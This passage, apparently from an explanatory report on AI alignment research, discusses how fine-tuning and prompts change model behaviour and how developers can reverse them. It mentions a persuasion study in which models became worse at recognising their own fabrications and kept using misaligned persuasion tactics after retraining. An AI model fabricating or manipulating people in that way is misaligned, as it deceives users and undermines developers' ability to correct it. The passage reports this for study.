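In the persuasion study, reinforcement learning made the models worse at recognising their own fabrications. Further training restored this ability almost completely, but the models kept using misaligned tactics about as often as before. Heyman and Vandeputte note, citing previous research, that fine-tuning for an ordinary task can also weaken a model's earlier safety training. A prompt with instructions for the same task leaves that training in the weights, though it may change the model's behaviour while it is present.

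How quickly a developer can undo fine-tuning depends on what the developer has kept. Maiya and colleagues used LoRA and released the trained matrices separately from the original models, so removing them restores the originals exactly. OpenAI could return to an earlier GPT-4o, but doing so also removed any improvements from the update. If no clean copy exists, the developer has to train the fault out, and the persuasion experiments suggest this could be slow or incomplete if the original reward stays in place.

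A prompt is easier to withdraw than training, but withdrawing it may not completely reset a conversation already under way. The model's earlier replies remain in its context, and the "Tell me more" test suggests that a single reply in a different style can make later replies more like it. After correcting a faulty prompt, a developer may need to start new conversations or remove the affected replies.
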